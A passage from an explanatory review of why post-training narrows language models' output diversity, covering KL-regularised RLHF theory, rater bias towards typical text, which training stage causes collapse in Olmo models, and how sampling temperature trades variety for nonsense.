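GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that training often narrows a model because the model that best satisfies the objective is itself narrow, so unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation would not help. They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, the one with the higher reward ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

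Raising β is only a partial remedy, because a stronger penalty preserves bad answers along with good ones. In a small simulation, the model collapsed onto the option with the highest reward when β was low. When β was high, it covered the good options better, though still imperfectly, but chose poor ones more often.

The value of β also determines when a rare answer can overtake a common one. To become as likely as the common answer, the rare one needs a reward that is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. The anecdote starts out 2.5 times less likely than the pun, so it would need a lead of about 0.09 with β = 0.1, but only 0.02 with β = 0.02. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rare one 1.0. The formula predicted that the model would switch to favouring the rare answer as β fell past 0.13,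 and it did. Weakening the penalty therefore shifts the model from the answer most likely under the reference model to the one with the highest reward, and the two are about equally likely only near the crossover.

A common explanation for collapse blames the direction of the KL penalty. Standard RLHF averages over the trained model's answers, a form of KL that has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution. The reverse arrangement, which averages over the reference model's answers, has a reputation for covering all the peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these reputations come from models too simple to match their target, and that swapping the direction in RLHF changes the target itself. The best model then gives each answer a probability of

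β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three jokes, the pun's share would be 75 per cent with β = 0.1 and 93 per cent with β = 0.02. This is somewhat less extreme than under the standard penalty, but the pun still dominates.

When rewards are equal, the exponential factors cancel. If all three jokes earned 1.0, the best model would tell them in the original proportions of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every incorrect answer 0. If the reference model gives one correct solution 98 per cent of the time and a second correct solution 2 per cent of the time, the best trained model will keep that ratio between them, however low β is set.

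GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a solution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, a model that starts out lopsided and stays lopsided has collapsed, even though training has not reduced the variety among its correct answers. With equal rewards, the formula explains why reinforcement learning fails to restore rare good answers, but not why it would remove them.

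### How closely real training follows the theory

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same exact solution, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The exponential function is never zero, so any answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability. This is correct, whereas without a penalty the best model would tell only the pun. But with β = 0.02, the anecdote would appear about once in 55,000 requests, too rarely for any user to distinguish from never.

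The objective also barely rewards preserving such small probabilities. With β = 0.02, the best mixture of jokes scores 0.98622, while always telling the pun scores 0.98614. With β = 0.1, always telling the pun is clearly worse, scoring 0.931 against 0.955 for the best mixture. The KL penalty can protect variety when it is strong relative to the differences in reward, but the guarantee of a nonzero probability is too weak to matter in ordinary use.

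A better objection is that the theory describes the end point of training, while developers usually stop earlier. Suppose an idealised training process has no KL penalty, and each step multiplies the probability of every answer by e^r and rescales the results. After ten steps, the jokes have exactly the probabilities in the table for β = 0.1, and after 50 steps they have those for β = 0.02. Stopping early therefore has the same effect here as a stronger penalty, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the two had similar effects. It preserves variety by giving up some reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds that early stopping can reduce the problem but not remove it, because training still moves towards the same target.

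Real models can be far from that target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on chat prompts, using a reward model and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of distinct kinds of answer stayed at 4.0 with one algorithm and fell to 3.9 with the other, while diversity of wording rose from 0.41 to about 0.5. The overall loss of diversity was much smaller than you would expect from the three-joke example. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or many answers may have earned similar rewards.

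The theory also does not explain why a larger β made the summaries in Kirk and colleagues' study less varied. The exact solution explains well which way RLHF pushes a model, but it cannot predict how far a particular training run will push it.

### Narrowing among equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a case in which the theory predicts no change in the balance between correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each and 0 for anything else. This was RLVR, not RLHF. The best model would keep the two numbers in their original proportions. Instead, in all but one of the runs with a standard KL penalty, the model ended up giving a single answer. It was usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start, but apparently 2 in some runs. (The researchers used a correction to the rewards, called MARA, to keep both answers in many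 runs.)

The target alone cannot explain a run that ends on the less likely answer. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the process of maximising average reward, which reinforcement learning researchers call expected return. They define an outcome's advantage, a, as its reward minus the average reward of what the model currently produces. If p is an outcome's current probability, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

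p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Each advantage is multiplied by a probability because the model learns from its own samples. An outcome that comes up more often receives more updates, so it can become more likely than another that is just as good.

Suppose the chatbot produces its coffee pun with probability 0.25, the riddle with 0.15, the anecdote with 0.10 and gibberish with 0.50. Each joke earns a reward of 1 and gibberish earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and each joke has an advantage of 0.5. Training raises each joke's score in proportion to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.125 for the pun, 0.075 for the riddle and 0.05 for the anecdote. The pun's score therefore rises fastest, although all three jokes are equally good, and its lead grows as it becomes more common.

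This effect depends on the model still producing some worse answers. If the three jokes were its only outputs and all earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and their probabilities would not change. The pressure therefore weakens as bad outputs become rare. When training includes a KL penalty, the exact solution preserves the original proportions of equally rewarded answers. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under expected return, which is too strong for training with this penalty. They accept that the penalty opposes the pressure, but argue that developers have to tune it carefully. Their theorem also assumes each outcome has its own adjustable score, whereas a language model uses the same parameters to produce all its answers.

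A simulation supports their explanation. A program moved through a grid towards one of two end points with the same reward. It could reach one by 35 paths and the other by seven. The program found both early in training, but by the end it went to the 35-path end point nearly every time, even though the researchers gave it a bonus for acting randomly. When they divided each reward by how often the program had recently reached that end point, it continued to visit both about equally. An idea that a chatbot can express in many ways may have a similar advantage over one with few natural wordings.

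Sinha and colleagues also used a KL penalty to train Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on puzzles with several valid solutions. Dividing rewards by frequency raised the share of valid solutions the model found from 16 to 44 per cent on one kind of puzzle, from 32 to 90 per cent on a second and from 10 to 61 per cent on a third. This is good evidence that frequency affects which solutions a model keeps finding after RLVR. But the experiment compares two ways of training, so it does not show how much variety the standard method removed from the original model.

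Dymetman offers another explanation for narrowing in RLVR. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores the same as one that varies its correct answers, so nothing in the objective counteracts an accidental drift towards one of them. If the penalty has a very small weight β, the ideal solution is the original model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in their original proportions. Such a model would be perfectly reliable without losing any correct answers. But a real model may not be able to remove the wrong answers without disturbing the correct ones, because the same parameters produce both.

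When training cannot reach the ideal model, a small β favours accuracy over variety. Dymetman's toy example has three correct answers and two wrong ones. One model is right 93 per cent of the time and keeps the three correct answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer in 88 per cent of cases. The narrower model scores higher when β is below about 0.06. It is easier to be right nearly every time by repeating one safe answer than by learning the exact boundary between correct and wrong answers. Dymetman supports this argument with small-scale examples, so it is still unclear how much of the narrowing in full-sized models it explains.

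### Raters' preference for typical text

So far, the reward has stood for how good an answer is. It may also reflect how familiar the answer sounds. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about a prompting method for recovering variety, applies this idea to preference data. It models the reward as

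r(y) = true quality(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where π_ref is the base model and α measures how much raters favour typical text. (The full model also includes a noise term for each prompt, which cancels out.) The base model stands in for typicality because it learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality(y) / β)

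where ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is above zero, the exponent is greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Among equally good answers, this works like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

Suppose the three jokes are equally good and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. Squaring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the pun a probability of about 0.66, the riddle 0.24 and the anecdote 0.11. The pun gains 16 percentage points only because it was already the most typical joke. If α were five times β, the exponent would be 6 and the pun's probability would be about 0.95.

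To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset from Nvidia in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token under the base versions of Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They estimated how well the difference in log-probability within a pair predicted which answer people rated as more helpful.

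The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a margin of 0.07. An α of 0.57 means that if one answer's tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable as the other's, people rate the more probable answer as more helpful about 64 per cent of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave lower values of 0.46 and 0.49.

These values must be converted before they go into the exponent, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, the total is 20 times the average, so an α of 0.57 must be divided by 20, which gives about 0.03. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.3, and the pun's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Without the conversion, the exponent would be 6.7 and the share 97 per cent. The correct α is smaller still for longer answers,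 and the formula is only approximate when answers differ in length.

The measured bias is evidence of a preference for typical text, but at this strength it produces severe narrowing only when β is small. Some of the bias may be a preference for better writing, because one of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may be more probable under a base model. In another test, Zhang and colleagues found that five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four preference datasets. They did not match those pairs for quality, and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets, so this result is weaker evidence of human bias.

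The formula also uses the base model as the reference for the KL penalty. In a pipeline like InstructGPT's, the reference is the SFT model, so the bias would multiply that model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. The bias still favours typical text, but it acts on a distribution that SFT may already have narrowed or broadened.

Collecting more comparisons would not solve the problem. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would also capture their preference for conventional answers.

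### How small majorities come to dominate

Narrowing can also occur when raters have no shared bias but disagree. Xiao and colleagues consider a question on which 51 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 49 per cent prefer answer B. An accurate reward model gives A a slightly higher reward. Without a KL penalty, the model that maximises reward always gives A, so the 49 per cent never see the answer they prefer.

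A KL penalty softens this result. If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the odds of A in the best model are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

| Raters who prefer A | Share of A, β = 1 | Share of A, β = 0.1 | Share of A, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the model's answers match the raters' preferences only because the reference model started out neutral. Suppose it instead favoured A by 99 to 1, while 70 per cent of raters preferred B. With β = 1, the best model would still give A about 98 per cent of the time, because the strong penalty preserves the reference model's bias. With β = 0.1, the penalty is weak enough that the best model would exaggerate the majority's preference and give B about 98 per cent of the time.

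Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided references are common, at least for individual answers. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt from Llama 2 7B or the smaller OPT-1.3B, one was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other under the reference model. The reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens and shrinks with every token added. The result is limited evidence about opinions, because a model can express the same opinion in countless ways, and the opinion's total probability may be high even if each exact wording is rare.

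Combining everyone's comparisons in one reward model also discards information about who prefers what. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward cannot align a model with groups whose preferences conflict. In its example, training follows the majority and ignores the minority. The amplification in the table, which Xiao and colleagues describe, is a separate problem because it occurs even when the reward model represents the overall split perfectly.

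A model that reproduces the split in users' preferences can satisfy fewer people than one that always gives the majority's answer. Suppose 60 per cent of users want puns and 40 per cent want riddles, and the chatbot cannot tell which group a user belongs to. Always telling a pun satisfies 60 per cent of users on a single request, while telling puns 60 per cent of the time and riddles 40 per cent satisfies only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving the majority's answer therefore works best when users ask once and say nothing about their tastes. Variety becomes more valuable when they can ask again, compare several answers or tell the model what they prefer.

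## Which stage of training causes the narrowing, and how much of what is lost is error?

Preference training tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, but so can the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that usually comes before it, if the model learns to imitate a narrow set of examples. Researchers can tell the two effects apart by testing the same model after each stage. They also need to check which answers have disappeared, because a model that stops making varied mistakes scores lower on diversity without becoming less useful.

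### A misattribution to RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a widely repeated early account by a writer called Janus, blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but had not trained with RLHF. Janus compared it with davinci, an untuned GPT-3 model.

Janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" several times at temperature 1. It kept giving almost the same reply, that there is no one answer to the question, and often gave its next token a probability above 99 per cent. Davinci's replies varied much more. When Janus asked both models for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

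Raising the temperature, which normally makes a model repeat itself less, did not undo the effect. At 1.4 the replies about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. When Janus edited replies partway through and let the model continue, it usually came back to the same ending, that each person has to decide whether bugs are real.

Janus blamed RLHF in the post's original title, then added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used it on text-davinci-002. Janus had by then discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and none had questioned the assumption. OpenAI had said only that the InstructGPT models it sold were trained on the same human feedback data as the models in its research paper, using a "similar but slightly different" method. That method turned out to be supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. A model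 can therefore collapse without reinforcement learning, although ratings still determined which samples this one imitated.

Conjecture, the AI safety company where Janus had done the work, later tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reports that the preference for 97 did not reappear. It also compares the models' entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. In another of Janus's examples, the narrator of a story kept walking out. The base model, davinci, also ended the story this way in six of its first ten continuations at a low temperature.

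Conjecture's explanation was that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model near the base model, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. This is only partly convincing, because InstructGPT's penalty kept the model near its SFT version, not the base model. Conjecture also acknowledges in the post that GPT-4's poor calibration after post-training, which became known later, is a case where entropy did fall.

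A comment under the post raises a more basic problem, which is that next-token entropy can miss sameness of plot or theme. A model might spread its probability over many possible next words and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's. Next-token entropy works well for a random number, where one token is the whole answer. Conjecture's results are therefore good evidence that RLHF need not cause the collapse Janus saw with random numbers, but weak evidence about poems and stories.

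### Studies that test each stage

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a series of models under controlled conditions and, after each step, measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from the diversity of finished outputs. They found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This supports the commenter's objection, since a researcher who measured only one kind of diversity could blame the wrong stage.

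For stories, preference training seems to be the main cause of the narrowing. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier generations of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, each with 7 billion parameters. Both SFT and DPO reduced diversity, but DPO had a much stronger effect on two of the measures. RLVR, a later addition to the training recipe, changed little. The paper describes the DPO result as an effect of reward modelling, although DPO has no separate reward model.

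Evidence from RLHF with a reward model is more limited. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses fell continuously during the RLHF stage. However, the run combined several kinds of reward, some based on known correct answers. A fall in entropy also doesn't show whether the answers that became rarer were good.

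In reasoning tasks, SFT looks like the main cause of the narrowing. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that pass@1 improved during SFT while pass@k quickly got worse, and that later reinforcement learning did not restore it. They attribute the drop to the model settling on one line of reasoning and one final answer for each question, which makes further attempts little help if that answer is wrong.

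These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different tasks and training data, and because a stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left. Comparing several training routes from one base model makes it easier to see how much the order of the stages and the data matter.

### Three training routes from Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions. All the models used the same sampling settings, with a temperature of 0.6, which understated the base model's variety by about 11 per cent compared with its recommended settings.

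The models followed three routes:

- The Think models learned to reason before answering. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models, and they also went through DPO and RLVR.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The Allen Institute applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

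The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think models' loss of variety came at SFT, while the Instruct models also lost a good deal at DPO. However, Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT. Variety fell from 100 per cent to 38 in the first round of SFT, rose to 62 in the second, then fell to 39 after DPO and 34 after RLVR. SFT can therefore add variety to a model that has already narrowed, at least when the new examples come from more sources.

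Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety not to rely on one or two teacher models. This is sensible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the second round of SFT also removed the written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. A direct test would train the same base model on sets of examples that differed only in how many models wrote them.

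How much a stage appears to narrow a model also depends on the stages before it. On the Instruct route, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points of variety, or 37 per cent. On the Think route, it removed four of the remaining 38, or about 11 per cent. DPO can therefore look like a major cause of narrowing in one model and nearly harmless in another that SFT has already narrowed. This could help explain why some studies attribute the narrowing to DPO and others to SFT.

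Averages also hide some large changes on individual tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21 points and RLVR then cut it by 37. On XSum, a news summarisation task, DPO cut variety by 44 points and RLVR had almost no effect.

RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model much. But the RL-Zero models also gained little reliability. Their first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50 to 61 per cent, compared with 56 for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. They may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little. The type of reward also seemed to matter, since models rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the variety and those rewarded for working code kept 88.

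None of the three routes uses RLHF as InstructGPT did. Other models wrote most of the examples and preference data, and the reinforcement learning on the Think and Instruct routes used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The study is strong evidence that post-training narrows a model, but it can't show how much a reward model fitted to human comparisons would contribute to the narrowing.

### What the Olmo models lost

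On many tasks, the final Think and Instruct models varied their wording more than the base model, but not their meaning. For story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to about 0.80, but embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all tasks, the effective number of different answers among 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. A user who asked for another version could therefore get new sentences with much the same content.

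The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. They made the Think models skip the reasoning and compared the final answers. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by about 32 on geometry problems, with no gain in embedding diversity on either.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that removing the reasoning did not restore variety on any task, but their scores for summaries contradict this. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and rose from 0.09 to 0.22 for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries also got much worse. An AI judge preferred the Think model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98 per cent of the time with reasoning, but only 50 per cent without it. Some of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries.

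### Separating errors from good answers

A program can check the answers to six of the tasks. For these, the researchers measured the variety among all 16 answers and then among the correct ones alone. If variety falls among all the answers but not among the correct ones, training has removed only errors, but a fall among the correct ones is a real narrowing.

On geometry problems, the average distance between answers fell from 0.198 for the base model to 0.101 for the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.097. Between correct answers, it fell from 0.145 to 0.087, a drop of 0.058. The second drop is 60 per cent of the first, so about 60 per cent of the lost variety was real narrowing and the rest came from removing errors.

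The researchers estimated that real narrowing accounted for over 83 per cent of the loss on instruction following, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. This difference makes sense because the instruction-following test checks requirements such as length and format, so answers with very different content can all pass, and a model has a lot of acceptable variety to lose. On HumanEval, most of the base model's varied programs did not work.

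These percentages are approximate. The published scores for the final Think and Instruct models imply somewhat higher shares of real narrowing, 60 to 71 per cent on mathematics and over 90 per cent on instruction following. The discrepancy is larger for MBPP, another programming test, where the paper reports 38 per cent but the final models' scores imply 62 to 65 per cent. The HumanEval figure also depends on a small sample of correct answers, because the base model solved only 1.6 per cent of the problems on the first attempt and 14 per cent within 16 attempts. These results therefore do not show that narrowing in code is nearly always harmless.

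In exchange, post-training mainly made the models more reliable on GSM8K, and hardly changed which problems they could solve at all. Every model, including the base model, solved 94 to 97 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts. Think solved 93 per cent on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model.

This also affects majority voting, in which software samples several answers and keeps the most common one. With 16 answers, voting raised the base model's score from 56 to 80 per cent but Think's by only 0.4 points, because Think kept solving the same problems and missing the same ones. If Think's chance of solving each problem had been an independent 93 per cent on every attempt, voting would have brought its score close to 100 per cent. Even with less variety, Think did better with a single answer than the base model did with a vote among 16.

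Comparing two models with similar accuracy is a better test of whether variety helps voting. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49 per cent of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Voting raised the RL-Zero model's score by 15 points and the Think model's by seven. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that variety is useful even when every problem has one right answer.

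Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of questions with tempting false answers. Variety helps only when the wrong answers are more scattered than the right ones. If a model's most common answer is a misconception, taking more samples makes it more likely that the vote will select it.

No program can mark stories as correct, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini compare the models' stories with the base model's. The final Think and Instruct models each won over 97 per cent of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Most of both changes occurred during SFT, after which the Instruct model already won 93 per cent of comparisons and had an effective number of 3.2.

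The AI judge may prefer the conventional style of other assistants. The base model was also a weak opponent, since Thennal D K and Hatzel had found its stories incoherent. RL-Zero models kept all the base model's variety in stories and won only about half their comparisons with it, as you would expect if training had barely changed their writing. We can't tell from these results how many of the lost stories a reader would have wanted.

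### Several views within one answer

Diversity can also fall without much loss to the reader in a way that sorting answers into right and wrong does not capture. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that a trained model's longer answer often contains information that a base model would have spread over several answers. The title contrasts distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, with Overton pluralism, in which one answer presents the range of reasonable views, like the Overton window of positions that people consider acceptable in public debate.

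Suppose a base model answers ten requests about whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Six answers argue for a ban and four against. If we count answers by position, the effective number is 1.96. A trained model then gives ten answers that all present both sides, and the effective number falls to 1. The diversity score has nearly halved, although each reader now sees both sides instead of one.

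Lake and colleagues had a model classify answers as "yes", "no", "both" or "other" to detect whether training had combined views or removed some. A shift from separate "yes" and "no" answers to "both" is evidence that training combined them. Most diversity scores cannot distinguish these two cases. Scores based on embeddings may also exaggerate the loss of diversity when the combined answers are longer.

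This helps interpret the Olmo results on PRISM, which includes questions about contested values. Embedding diversity fell by 78 per cent in both the Think and Instruct models. In the base model, answers to the same question contradicted each other somewhat more than they implied each other. In the final Instruct model, the balance had shifted slightly towards agreement. This could mean that Instruct's answers now consistently took one side, or that they consistently presented both. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot identify which perspectives disappeared.

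An answer that combines views can present two well-argued cases, or it can be almost empty, as when text-davinci-002 replied that there was no one answer about whether bugs are real. It may also leave out a third position that appeared only occasionally in the base model's answers. Some requests cannot be met by combining answers. A model can list ten story ideas in one reply, but it cannot write ten different stories as one story. The argument therefore works best for questions that call for information or balanced discussion.

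### Diversity among good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose counting only variety that people can use. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, requires answers to differ in meaning and to be good enough. In its simplest form, it is

number of different valid answers / number of answers sampled

Suppose model A writes ten programs. Only three run, and each does something different, so A scores three out of ten, or 0.3. Model B also writes ten programs. Nine run, but they do only five different things between them, so B scores 0.5. B's working programs are less varied than A's, but a user who asks for ten programs gets five different working ones from B and only three from A.

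The researchers tested this on models from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 families, using 108 programming prompts. Each prompt described the kind of input a program would receive but left its purpose open, and each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if they gave identical outputs on all the test inputs.

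Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than SFT models, by 0.77 standard deviations, but their valid programs alone were less varied, by 1.31 standard deviations. Although they wrote more duplicates, they also wrote enough extra working programs to make up for them. For these tasks, preference training therefore reduces variety among valid programs but gives users more useful variety overall.

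(To compare sets of different sizes, the researchers used a version of the score based on pairs of programs. It counts a working program and a broken one as different, which can flatter a model whose programs often fail.)

They also tested creative writing with 100 prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini to rate the quality and similarity of the stories on scales from 0 to 1. For each pair, the score is

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

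Preference-tuned models again had more effective diversity than SFT models, by 1.54 standard deviations. When the researchers measured diversity without accounting for quality, the preference-tuned models were less diverse by 2.39 standard deviations.

The result for stories depends heavily on how the formula weights quality. Two stories, each with a quality of 0.5 and with a similarity of 0.2, score 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.20. Two better but more similar stories, each with a quality of 0.8 and with a similarity of 0.5, score 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.32. Someone who wants two polished stories might agree with ranking the second pair higher, but an author looking for an unusual premise might not.

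The study does not isolate the effect of classic RLHF either. It includes Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with PPO, but compares it only with the base model. The comparisons with SFT use Tülu models, which went through DPO and in some cases a further stage of reinforcement learning. The study's main contribution is showing that a model can score low on overall diversity and still produce a larger number of different, usable answers.

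### Lighthouse keepers in the training data

A model's narrow choice of stories can come from its training examples. Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of 11 words that recurred in stories they generated with four smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute. Each model answered each of five versions of "write a story" 1,000 times, and 88 per cent of the 20,000 stories contained at least one of the words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 per cent of the stories, "keeper" in 48 per cent and the name Elias in 26.5 per cent.

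The models did not learn this pattern by copying typical human fiction. Elias occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 novels. The rate was also low in Olmo 3's training data, at 4 per million in the fiction used for pretraining and 53 per million in the stories used for post-training.

The researchers could check each stage of post-training because Olmo's data is public. The table shows how many stories contained at least one of the 11 words.

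| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with at least one of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The words were more common in the smaller datasets used in the later stages of training. In UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, they appeared in 14 per cent of 341 stories. Hamilton and Mimno think this suggests that small datasets can have disproportionate influence when developers combine them with powerful preference training. They suggest that all current models have probably learned from similar data, which would explain why different companies' models write about the same lighthouse keeper.

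The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows such amplification is possible. Suppose a model writes stories with these words 4 per cent of the time before preference training. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of about half a point would raise their share to 88 per cent. The training data would not need many lighthouse stories, as long as training consistently favoured them over the alternatives.

Whether it did is still uncertain. The researchers counted only the preferred story in each preference pair. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs would have given the model little reason to favour them. SFT also supplied about 70 per cent of the stories containing the words, even though such stories made up a smaller share of its data. The later stages may still have mattered more, and Thennal D K and Hatzel found that the SFT version of Olmo 3 repeated itself less than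 the versions after DPO and RLVR.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and towards safer material. A gentle tale about a clockmaker or a lighthouse keeper would fit. They did not retrain Olmo 3 without the suspect stories, which would be the most direct way to test whether Elias came from them.

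## Can users still reach the lost range by asking for it?

If an assistant tends to write stories about lighthouse keepers, a user can ask for one about a bus driver and will get it. In that case, training has only changed what the model writes when the prompt leaves the choice open. The loss would be more serious if the model still produced the same kind of story, or took the same side of an argument, after clear instructions to do something else. Rewording the prompt would then help little, and the user would need a model with different training.

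*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which instructions to take another perspective become less effective. An assistant that suggests chicken recipes until the user mentions being vegan, then only vegan ones, has a narrow default but is fully steerable. Researchers can't separate the two problems using the usual diversity scores, because they compute those scores from repeated answers to a neutral prompt.

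Steering doesn't help users who don't know what to ask for, such as those who want a surprising story. They need a way to get varied answers to an open request, for example, by raising the temperature or asking for several answers at once.

### Why a higher temperature adds nonsense faster than ideas

Suppose a trained model is about to name the hero of a story. It gives "Elias" a probability of 99 per cent and "Maria" 0.9 per cent, and spreads the last 0.1 per cent evenly over 10,000 tokens that make no sense there. Raising the temperature has these effects:

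| Temperature | Elias | Maria | Any unsuitable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 96.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 79.3% | 3.5% | 17.2% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 makes the name Maria about twice as likely, but it makes nonsense 14 times as likely. Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, which increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor, and thousands of tokens have very small probabilities. Nonsense can also appear at any token, while the model names its hero only once. If all 100 tokens of an opening paragraph carried the same risk, about 76 per cent of paragraphs would contain at least one nonsense token at 1.2, compared with 10 per cent at 1.

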